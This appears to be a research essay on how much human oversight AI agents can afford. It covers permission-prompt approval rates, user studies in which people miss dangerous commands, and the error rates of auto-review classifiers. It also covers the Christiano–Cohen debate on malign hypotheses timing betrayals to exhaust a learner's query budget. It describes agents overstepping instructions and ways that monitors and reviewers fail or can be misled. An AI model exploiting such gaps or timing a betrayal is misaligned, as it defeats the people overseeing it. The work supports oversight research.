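How often an agent asks its user for approval depends on what it may do without asking. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files and run commands but can't reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user if Codex had been asking for approval.

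*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, most of whom used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. The agents took about two million actions, or roughly 110 per session. If 7.2% of those actions needed approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the average session would produce about eight prompts. If every shell command needed approval, it would produce about 50. Some users face many more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

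Clarifying questions are rarer. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and that users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. A turn is the work it does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code instead asked more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But Baumann and colleagues studied developers who had chosen to publish their sessions, while Anthropic analysed 500,000 sessions from its general users.

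Anthropic also classified why Claude Code stopped. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. A hired overseer could judge whether a command looks dangerous, but often couldn't say which approach the user would prefer.

### What users approve

Users approve almost all of Claude Code's permission prompts. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

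A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI had a model review the 720 requests in its snapshot, and the model refused only seven. If seven is about right, a user who approves every request without reading it will be right 99% of the time. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they look at plans more closely. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so the difference in rejection rates is weak evidence that they approve requests carelessly.

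Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

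*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed a smaller group of 16 users and found that only three read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

The prompts are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most show only a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. An uninformative prompt was involved in 31 of them, and in about 80 others the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions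 start with permission prompts switched off.

### Whether users notice a dangerous request

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

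The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people working on real projects might do better. Part of the decline could also be because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low for users' answers to be dependable.

People did better in two smaller studies where bad requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no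 reason to refuse.

The volunteers took about twice as long when they checked more carefully. Those given conventional prompts took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group, which also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's actions, took 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5%. A third group, which saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action, took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%. The difference between these last two groups could be due to chance.

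*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked about every action took about eight seconds per prompt and blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved most of the resulting requests, and blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

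| Who answered | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | one per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, conventional prompt | 1 in 2 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, facts arranged by consequence | 1 in 2 | 76% |

The people and tasks differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the first row is closest to normal use, where nearly every request is harmless.

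### Classifiers that answer for the user

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a model that reviews requests in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without review. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier unless a narrow rule allows them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about the actions it has flagged.

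Anthropic measured its errors on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real excesses missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the 17% figure is compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

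Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

After the seven refusals by OpenAI's reviewer, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. It therefore asked the user three questions for every 10,000 actions. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial cases where an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead the reviewer and that it wouldn't reliably stop a model that was hiding its intentions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a guide to its code editor, describes a similar option, but manual approval is still the editor's default.

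Using a classifier to reduce the number of queries would be riskier for a learner that asks questions, because the designer would be trusting a second model to be right in the cases where the first was unsure.

### A working day of prompts

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, or four hours a day over a five-day week. Suppose one of them works eight hours a day and receives 20 permission prompts for each hour with the agent, or 80 a day. Suppose also that each prompt takes 16 seconds to answer, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, and that the user needs another 30 seconds to resume what they were doing.

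80 × (16 + 30) seconds ≈ 61 minutes

That is 13% of the working day. The table varies the number of prompts and the time spent on each, using the eight seconds from Yan's study and the 33 seconds people took when Hossain and colleagues showed them the full facts. All figures include 30 seconds to resume work.

| Prompts per hour with the agent | 8 seconds to answer | 16 seconds to answer | 33 seconds to answer |
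|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% of the day | 3% | 4% |
| 20 | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| 60 | 32% | 38% | 53% |

The bottom-right figure is impossible, because answering would take 63 minutes of every hour with the agent. A user who gets a prompt every minute can't read each one carefully and also do other work.

The 30 seconds for resuming work is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Someone who is just watching the agent has no other work to resume, so 80 prompts would take 21 minutes. If refocusing took two minutes after each prompt, the total would be three hours.

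Forty-six seconds of a software engineer's time costs $1.53 at the $120 an hour that recruiters advertise, slightly more than the $1.30 Banerjee and colleagues assume for a crowdworker's label. A thousand developers who each answered 80 prompts a day would take less than 18 working days to exceed the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2. But few of those answers would be careful judgements if the developers behaved like Anthropic's testers.

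### Why more prompts can catch less

Imagine a long session in which an agent makes 200 requests. One is dangerous and is equally likely to come at any point. Suppose the user would catch it 17% of the time if it were among the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that, a simplified version of Anthropic's results. If the agent asks about everything, the user's chance of catching it is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

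Suppose a filter decides which requests the user sees, with the same error rates as the quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier. It flags 17 of the harmless requests and has a 93.4% chance of flagging the dangerous one. The user sees about 18 prompts, few enough to stay at the 17% rate.

93.4% × 17% ≈ 16%

| Requests the user sees | Number of prompts | Chance of catching the dangerous one | Time at 46 seconds each |
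|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 8% | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| Only those the filter flags | about 18 | 16% | 14 minutes |

The larger query budget takes 11 times as long as the smaller one and is half as likely to catch the dangerous request. If the prompts annoyed half of users into switching them off, the average chance of catching it would fall to 4%.

With only 18 prompts, the user would also have time to read more about each one. If they then caught 76% of the unsafe requests they saw, as the best group in Hossain and colleagues' study did, the overall chance of catching an unsafe request would be 71%, and the prompts would take about 19 minutes.

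Asking less often helps only if the agent still asks about the dangerous requests. If it asked about a random tenth of its requests, the user would see a dangerous one only a tenth of the time and catch it less than 2% of the time. A learner that chooses which questions to ask could filter them well, but it might ask so many that its users stop reading them.

### Interrupting instead of approving

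Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise than approving each step. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users overseeing the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

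In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones to constant interruption. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent and review the results afterwards. The developers Baumann and colleagues studied rarely interrupted the agent, but they corrected it or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages.

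Most of this supervision, however, concerns the quality of the work. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't report using more safeguards to compensate.

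Users also have to notice that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The programmers readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that passed the available checks, even when they felt confident. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. A malign hypothesis would produce no failure that the user could see until it caused harm.

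Interrupting works best when the user can undo the damage. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but can't recall an email the agent has sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, an average session of 110 actions would contain about one irreversible action. Users could supervise the rest by watching and correcting, so an agent that reliably recognised its irreversible actions would need to ask permission only about once per session.

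## How many queries could a deployed system afford?

A developer that hires overseers can run out of money or run out of people, so the number of queries it can afford is

affordable queries = the smaller of (money ÷ cost per answer) and (labor time ÷ time per answer)

Suppose a developer has $1 billion for questions about the control systems of power stations, and each answer takes a specialist an hour and costs $100. The money would pay for 10 million answers. But if only 200 people understand these systems and each can spare 100 hours a year, they can give 20,000 answers a year. Doubling the budget would add answers only if higher pay persuaded the specialists to work longer or other people to learn the subject.

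### What different budgets buy

The table gives budgets in bits, where a budget of *n* bits means 2ⁿ answers. This makes the budgets easy to compare with weight ratios, which double with each bit of advantage that the malign programs have.

The first two rows show the sizes of collections that developers have already bought. The other rows are based on a budget of $1 billion a year, the middle of the estimates for what a leading laboratory spends on human data of all kinds.

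| Budget | Cost per answer | Answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many rankings as InstructGPT's training set | varies | 33,000 | 15.0 |
| As many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2 | varies | 1.4 million | 20.4 |
| $1 billion, hour-long expert answers | $100 | 10 million | 23.3 |
| $1 billion, dependable answers to short questions | $25 | 40 million | 25.3 |
| $1 billion, single labels | $1.30 | 770 million | 29.5 |
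| $1 billion, dependable live answers from one large group | $31.50 | 32 million | 24.9 |
| $1 billion, dependable live answers from small specialist groups | $150 | 6.7 million | 22.7 |

The live rows include the cost of paying people to wait for queries. This raises costs by about a quarter for a group that receives a thousand queries an hour and multiplies them by six for one that receives ten, though a factor of six is only 2.6 bits. The queries in the last row would keep about 75 of these smaller groups busy around the clock.

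For short, general questions, money would probably run out before labor. At $30 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 33 million hours, or a year of full-time work by some 17,000 people. Mercor's contractors already work around 15 million hours a year, judging by its daily payments and average rate. Still, buying 770 million quick judgements a year would be unprecedented, at nearly 150 times the pace of Meta's labelers.

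At $25 per answer, one answer in a hundred can also be wrong, but Kosoy's algorithm can't recover from even one mistake. The more questions it asks, the more reliable each answer has to be. For a 99% chance of no mistakes in six million answers, the error rate must be below about one in 600 million. If labelers are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each question needs about 120 votes, which cost about $160. A budget of $1 billion then buys about six million answers, or 22.6 bits instead of 25.3.

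### From queries to weight ratios

After its early halving queries, Kosoy's algorithm needs at most about as many queries as the weight ratio. A budget of 2²⁵ queries (25 bits) therefore covers a ratio of about 2²⁵. Each extra bit in the ratio doubles this maximum, so ten times as much money covers only 3.3 more bits.

If the number of queries grows with the square of the ratio, as Christiano expected for an inconsistent human, each extra bit quadruples the number needed, and the same number of queries covers only half as many bits.

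| Answers | Largest ratio if queries equal the ratio | Largest ratio if queries equal its square |
|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 33,000 | about 180 |
| 1.4 million | 1.4 million | about 1,200 |
| 10 million | 10 million | about 3,200 |
| 40 million | 40 million | about 6,300 |
| 770 million | 770 million | about 28,000 |

The bottom row is optimistic because single labels are too unreliable for this algorithm. In the more favourable column, realistic budgets allow ratios of roughly 2²⁰ to 2³⁰. A ratio of 2⁴⁰ would cost about $1.4 trillion, even at $1.30 per answer.

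No developer could afford the ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ that Christiano feared. It is about 70 bits beyond the largest budget in the table, so the developer would have to spend about 10²¹ times as much. If all eight billion people alive answered one question every second, they would need about five trillion years to answer 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

A stricter safety standard would require more queries. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano considered a designer who wants the chance of catastrophe to be at most slightly higher than if the human had been in control throughout. He thought the number of queries would have to grow at least in inverse proportion to the extra risk, so allowing 1% extra risk would require at least ten times as many queries as allowing 10%. Cohen doubted that any method could do better. Neither knew whether this requirement adds to the number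 of queries needed for the weight ratio or multiplies it. If it multiplies it, limiting the extra risk to 1% uses 6.6 bits (a factor of 100), and 40 million queries cover a ratio of only about 400,000.

The bound that Cohen and colleagues actually proved is too weak to use in a budget at all. Suppose their learner has only two possible actions, the true hypothesis starts with half of all the weight, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of losing it. This is about as easy as a learning problem gets, yet the bound is

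2 × 200³ × (24 × 2 + 12) = 960 million

That is more than the number of single labels $1 billion would buy, and the actual number of queries could be higher still.

### Could the number grow with the logarithm instead?

If the number of queries grew only with the logarithm of the weight ratio, almost any query budget would be enough. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 queries times a constant. Even if that constant were 300, a dataset the size of InstructGPT's would be large enough.

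Cohen gave a reason to expect this at the beginning. He imagined a learner whose first observation is a paragraph someone wrote. At least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else, so a single observation removes them. As long as this continues, each answer roughly halves the number of such hypotheses. Cohen wasn't convinced that this phase would ever end. Christiano replied that it must end if there are any malign hypotheses worth worrying about, because a competent one predicts correctly until it chooses not to.

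A query might remove less than half of the malign weight but more than a single hypothesis. Suppose each query removes a fixed share of the remaining malign weight. If that share is small, the number of queries needed to bring a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ down to one is about 69 divided by the share. At 1%, the learner needs about 6,900 queries, a tiny fraction of the 40 million dependable answers that $1 billion buys. At one part in a million, it needs about 69 million, which exceeds that budget. The budget is enough if each query removes at least one part in about 580,000.

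The disagreement therefore depends on how many malign hypotheses betray at the same moment. Christiano argued that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, around 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs must be simpler than the intended one, because adding bits to the malign program creates more of them, whether or not those bits do anything useful.

The number of queries needed depends on what the added bits do. If they do nothing, all the copies behave identically and betray at the same moment, so one answer removes them all. If the bits set the moment of betrayal, each copy can choose a different moment, and the learner may have to ask about each separately. Even a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ could therefore be manageable in the first case, but in the second the learner could never finish asking.

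### A total or a share of actions?

These calculations treat the budget as a fixed total. In the same discussion, Cohen wrote that he thinks instead about the long-run percentage of steps on which people would tolerate a query. This fits the design of the learner, which moves gradually from mostly training to mostly working alone. The training never ends, which Cohen and colleagues consider an obvious downside.

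If the travel agency's learner needed no queries beyond its first 487, running it ten times as long would reduce its query rate from 1.5% to 0.15%. If it kept asking at the same rate, it would make about 4,900 queries.

Turning a yearly total into a share requires knowing how many actions deployed systems take. Companies tend to publish counts of messages, tasks or tokens instead, so any estimate is rough. The best recent source is OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories, handled 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026.

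Many of these requests came from people chatting, and OpenRouter separates them from agents' requests by how each customer's access key is used. Agents tend to use tools in most requests and send requests in quick succession. In October, keys classed as agentic averaged 86,200 tokens per request, against about 3,500 for keys classed as human, because an agent usually sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step. The classification is imperfect, and a person could be closely supervising the requests made with an agentic key.

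An agentic request is a reasonable stand-in for one step by an agent. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, and 79% of that month's tokens came from agentic keys. At 86,200 tokens per request, that is about 2.3 billion agentic requests a week, or 120 billion a year.

Google's volume is larger. Its model services for developers process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). If its requests average about 15,000 tokens, as OpenRouter's did over the year, that is roughly 1.1 trillion requests a year. If they were all as long as OpenRouter's agentic requests, the total would be about 195 billion.

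The usual figure for ChatGPT is about 2.5 billion messages a day, from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. It dates from mid-2025, when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users, but Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* describes it as the latest that OpenAI has disclosed. The number is probably well above that now. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since passed a billion active users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* finds that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

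AI agents and features from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, completed 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). At that pace, they would complete about 29 billion a year. A single task may involve several actions.

The table shows how often each service could ask a question if it had $1 billion a year to spend.

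| What is counted | Number a year | Hour-long expert answers | Dependable answers | Single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce tasks | 29 billion | one in 2,900 | one in 720 | one in 37 |
| OpenRouter's agentic requests | 120 billion | one in 12,000 | one in 3,000 | one in 155 |
| ChatGPT messages, at the 2025 rate | 910 billion | one in 91,000 | one in 23,000 | one in 1,200 |
| Requests to Google's model services | 1.1 trillion | one in 110,000 | one in 28,000 | one in 1,500 |

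With one dependable answer for every 3,000 steps, an agent could ask questions only rarely. OpenRouter's agentic conversations averaged 112 turns in October, so if each turn is one request, about one conversation in 27 could include a question. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds, and an agent working at that pace without a break could ask a question about every seven hours.

This is close to how often Codex stops when a model reviews its requests first, three times in 10,000 actions. But it is far below the rate needed to ask about every irreversible action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own API, OpenRouter's agents would need about 950 million answers a year, which would cost around $24 billion if the answers had to be dependable. If the agents asked on 1.5% of steps, as the learner did in the travel agency, the answers would cost about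 $45 billion.

### Growing use

The share can also be calculated from the price of a single step, without knowing the volume. In the week of November 9, the average price for agentic keys on OpenRouter was 12 cents per million tokens, so one step, a request of 86,200 tokens, cost about one cent. A dependable answer at $25 costs as much as roughly 2,400 of these steps. A customer willing to double the cost of running an agent could therefore pay for one answer every 2,400 steps, or one every 24,000 if willing to add only 10%.

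Human answers are becoming more expensive by this measure. In the week of January 5, the price for agentic keys had been $1.00 per million tokens, more than eight times as high. If the price of tokens keeps falling and wages don't, a customer who spends a fixed share of the cost on oversight will get fewer answers for the same amount of machine work.

Use is also growing quickly. Google's developer traffic rose 40% in three months (Rijo). Salesforce's task count rose from 4 billion to 7.2 billion in one quarter (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of them manage at least three agents at once at some point each week (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). Among OpenAI's own researchers, use of coding agents has recently been doubling about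 every month, measured by what it would cost at list prices (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

If the number of steps agents take doubled every month for a year, it would grow 4,096-fold. A fixed number of queries that had covered one step in 3,000 would then cover about one in 12 million. Keeping the share at one in 3,000 would raise the yearly cost from $1 billion to about $4 trillion. Few services could grow this fast for a year, but even the 40% quarterly growth that Google reported would nearly quadruple the cost of querying a fixed share of steps in a year.

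Growth is less of a problem if the learner needs only a fixed number of answers, because once it has them it can take a million times as many actions without asking more questions. This requires every copy to learn from every answer, and all the copies to be learning the same thing. If a million firms each want their invoices handled in their own way, one firm's answers won't determine how another wants its invoices handled. At 1,000 queries per firm, the billion answers needed would cost $25 billion at the dependable price. Each firm's owner could answer 1,000 questions much more easily than any developer could pay for a billion answers.

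### What happens after a billion queries?

Christiano also used the figure of a billion in his main argument that a limited budget leaves a system exposed. He supposed that people are willing to query "only a billion points", and that there are a billion competent malign hypotheses whose gains are the learner's losses. He then ranked every moment when a betrayal could do harm, from the worst to the mildest.

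Christiano claimed that the learner must lose at least as much as it would from a betrayal at the billionth-worst moment. If it lost less, then at least one of the billion worst moments must have passed without a query, and a competent malign hypothesis would have betrayed the learner then and done more harm.

The argument also works, with a smaller loss, if the learner queries at random. Suppose there are two billion malign hypotheses and the learner still makes a billion queries. Its average chance of asking across the two billion worst moments is at most one half, so at some of these moments the chance is no higher than that. A hypothesis that betrays at one of them succeeds at least half the time, so the expected loss is at least half the harm of the two-billionth-worst moment. Christiano acknowledged that this wasn't a full proof, because it assumes that no single hypothesis has much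 influence over when the learner asks.

Cohen rejected that assumption. His learner doesn't have to identify the most dangerous moments in advance and save its queries for them, because the malign hypotheses make their predictions first and the learner asks when those predictions disagree with the true hypothesis's. If no malign hypothesis makes a treacherous prediction at a given moment, the learner doesn't need to ask, however dangerous such a prediction would have been.

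According to Cohen, a malign hypothesis then has two poor options as long as the true hypothesis stays plausible. Instead of a large betrayal, it can shift small amounts of probability between actions the human might really take. Or it can wait in case other malign hypotheses use up the queries and the operators then quietly raise the plausibility threshold α so that the learner asks less often.

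The second option requires some malign hypotheses to betray early, even though they gain nothing for themselves by doing so. Cohen compared the problem to people waiting for fruit on public trees to ripen, where those who don't cooperate eat it when it is almost ripe. Another participant replied that malign hypotheses might share some goals, so one could prefer another's near-certain success to a 0.1% chance of its own and be willing to sacrifice itself. Cohen thought a few might reason this way, but that most would see little of value in a world run by another malign hypothesis.

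Christiano's argument is strongest if the limit is fixed. After the billionth query, the operators must either switch the system off or let it act without asking, in which case the remaining malign hypotheses could influence its actions. Cohen assumes in his reply that the operators keep answering for as long as the system runs. He was willing to call it a success if each attempted betrayal still led to a query and the delays between attempts were long enough.

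A billion reliable answers would cost $25 billion, or 25 years of the $1 billion annual budget. At their current volume, OpenRouter's agents could make one query every 3,000 steps on that budget. If betrayals were no more frequent than that, the operators could keep paying for answers even with 2¹⁰⁰ malign hypotheses, though the queries would never end. But no theorem guarantees such long gaps between betrayals, and Christiano's example with N hypotheses has none.

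## Are training labels a fair guide to what oversight can bear?

The budgets calculated so far use prices and scale from language model training. Oversight differs from training in what an answer is worth, which questions come up and when they arrive. Each difference could change the number of affordable queries by a factor of ten or more, with some raising it and others lowering it. Breast screening and content moderation give some idea of how large these effects are, because organisations in both fields already pay for human judgements in bulk to prevent harm.

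### Answers that prevent harm are worth more

A developer buys training labels as long as they improve the model enough to justify their price. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons therefore show how many were worth buying for a chatbot in 2023. A company trying to prevent a disaster might buy far more.

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe pay two radiologists to read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), even though the second reading adds much less than the first. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 examinations in which the second radiologist didn't know the first one's verdict. The first readings found 616 cancers, or one for every 161 readings. The second readings found 82 more, or one for every 1,207, and also led to 530 more false alarms.

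False alarms made up 2.9% of all examinations in that study. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which the rate was 1.5% under standard double reading.

These expert judgements are quick. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that Norway's programme carried out 247,122 examinations in 2024, which required almost half a million readings. A reading took 41 seconds on average, and half took 25 seconds or less. The programme relied on 95 radiologists, who spent most of their working time on other things. Even at a cautious one minute per reading, all the readings would take only 6.5 person-years.

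Including follow-up work on suspicious cases, each examination took just under five minutes of radiologist time. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for experts, that costs about $8, so $1 billion would pay for 125 million such examinations instead of 10 million hour-long answers. Breast screening therefore raises the estimate for expert answers roughly tenfold. The higher estimate applies only to questions in a standard format, such as mammograms. It also requires enough experts, and Norway is already short of breast radiologists.

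### Harder questions

Most training prompts are ordinary requests. But a learner that asks questions does so when its hypotheses conflict, and people may also find those cases harder.

Hachey, Alex and Becker tested this in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, a study of active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label. Two astrophysics students marked the names of telescopes, galaxies and similar things in 1,000 sentences from scientific abstracts. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them, which is much like how a learner that asks questions would choose what to ask. On the sentences the models disagreed about most, the students agreed with each other less and took longer per word.

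However, the effect was weak. For whole sentences, the correlation between the models' disagreement and the students' agreement was between −0.09 and −0.15, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Asking about sentences the models disagreed on still reduced the labelled text needed to reach the same performance by 38.5%.

Later experiments also found small differences in labelling time. In *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023), the method that found the most examples of a rare category also selected the hardest items, which took almost a second (about 8%) longer than the average of 12.6 seconds. People labelling pictures of similar-looking animals for *dopanim* (2024) also needed almost a second more for pictures selected because the model's predictions were least certain. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out that simulated experiments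 miss this extra time because they treat every item as equally quick to label.

An extra 8% would hardly affect a query budget. But in these tasks even the hardest item is a single sentence or picture, and the labeler can't investigate further. Radiologists can investigate further, and the time they spend rises steeply when they do. The table uses the times Hovda and colleagues assumed, which they deliberately set above the recorded times.

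| Step | Share of examinations | Radiologist time per examination | Person-years in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate readings | 100% | 2 minutes | 6.5 |
| Consensus meeting | 7.2% | 12.5 minutes | 2.9 |
| Further tests | 3.2% | 60 minutes | 6.2 |

A mammogram goes to a consensus meeting if either of its two radiologists finds it at all suspicious, much as a single plausible hypothesis can force a learner to ask a question. The meeting takes about six times as long as the two readings together, and further tests take 30 times as long as the readings. Further tests for the 3.2% of women who have them take nearly as much radiologist time as reading everyone's mammogram twice.

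If oversight queries are like those cases, $25 is too low a price for a dependable answer. Having three software engineers each spend an hour on a question would cost about $540. At that price, $1 billion would buy 1.9 million answers instead of 40 million, so difficulty could lower the estimate by a factor of about 20.

Some questions remain too hard even for several experts. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* found that single readings caught 63.9% of cancers and double readings 68.6%. If the second radiologist's misses had been independent of the first's, and every suspicion had led to further tests, two readings would have caught

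1 − 0.361² ≈ 87%

One radiologist evidently missed most of the cancers that the other missed. Germany's programme also reads every mammogram twice, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* puts the programme's detection rate at about 70%. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible on the image. Extra overseers likewise can't supply a fact that the system's description leaves out.

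The best reply is that a learner that asks questions skips the easy cases, so its developer can save the experts for the hard ones. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) supports this use of experts. In that study, language models revised the written instructions for a labelling task with a small amount of expert help, and the revised instructions worked better than those the experts had developed themselves. The study recommends focusing scarce expert effort on difficult cases rather than on large amounts of routine labelling. It also found that having experts edit or check the instructions directly may not be the best use of their time. Saving experts for hard cases doesn't help when no available expert can answer the question. The overseer then has to refuse permission, which is safe only if the system can safely do nothing.

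### Queries that arrive together

Developers can spread labelling evenly over weeks, but they can't schedule an asking learner's questions. A malign hypothesis can choose when to force one.

The system described earlier makes 1,000 live queries an hour and has 63 people on duty, who each need three minutes per answer. Over a year it makes 8.76 million queries. If 20,000 extra queries arrived at once on a single morning, the yearly average would rise only from 1,000 an hour to 1,002.

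The 63 people can answer 1,260 queries an hour, and the usual flow takes up 1,000 of those. That leaves 260 an hour for the backlog:

20,000 / 260 ≈ 77 hours

Some agents would wait more than three days. Clearing the backlog within an hour would take 1,050 people, almost 17 times the normal staff. If the operator kept that many on duty all year in case of another peak, the pay per answer would rise from $1.89 to about $31. Preparing for a peak of this size therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of about 16. If the extra queries can wait until the following week, handling the peak adds almost no cost.

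Malign hypotheses might not produce such peaks. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same moments, but Christiano argued that they would avoid crowded ones. If Christiano is right, the yearly average would be a better guide.

A peak also takes less work for overseers if all the agents are asking the same question and can share one answer than if 20,000 agents are asking about 20,000 different situations.

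In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano also asked whether it is safe for all the well-behaved systems to stop and wait at once. Pausing one invoice program is harmless, but people could die if every program that routes ambulances paused together. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking a human never makes a safe system unsafe, and she agreed that people should question this assumption. She suggested avoiding the problem by starting with one AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of overseeing trillions of robots. That would leave far fewer systems to stall together, but it would not help a company that already runs a million agents.

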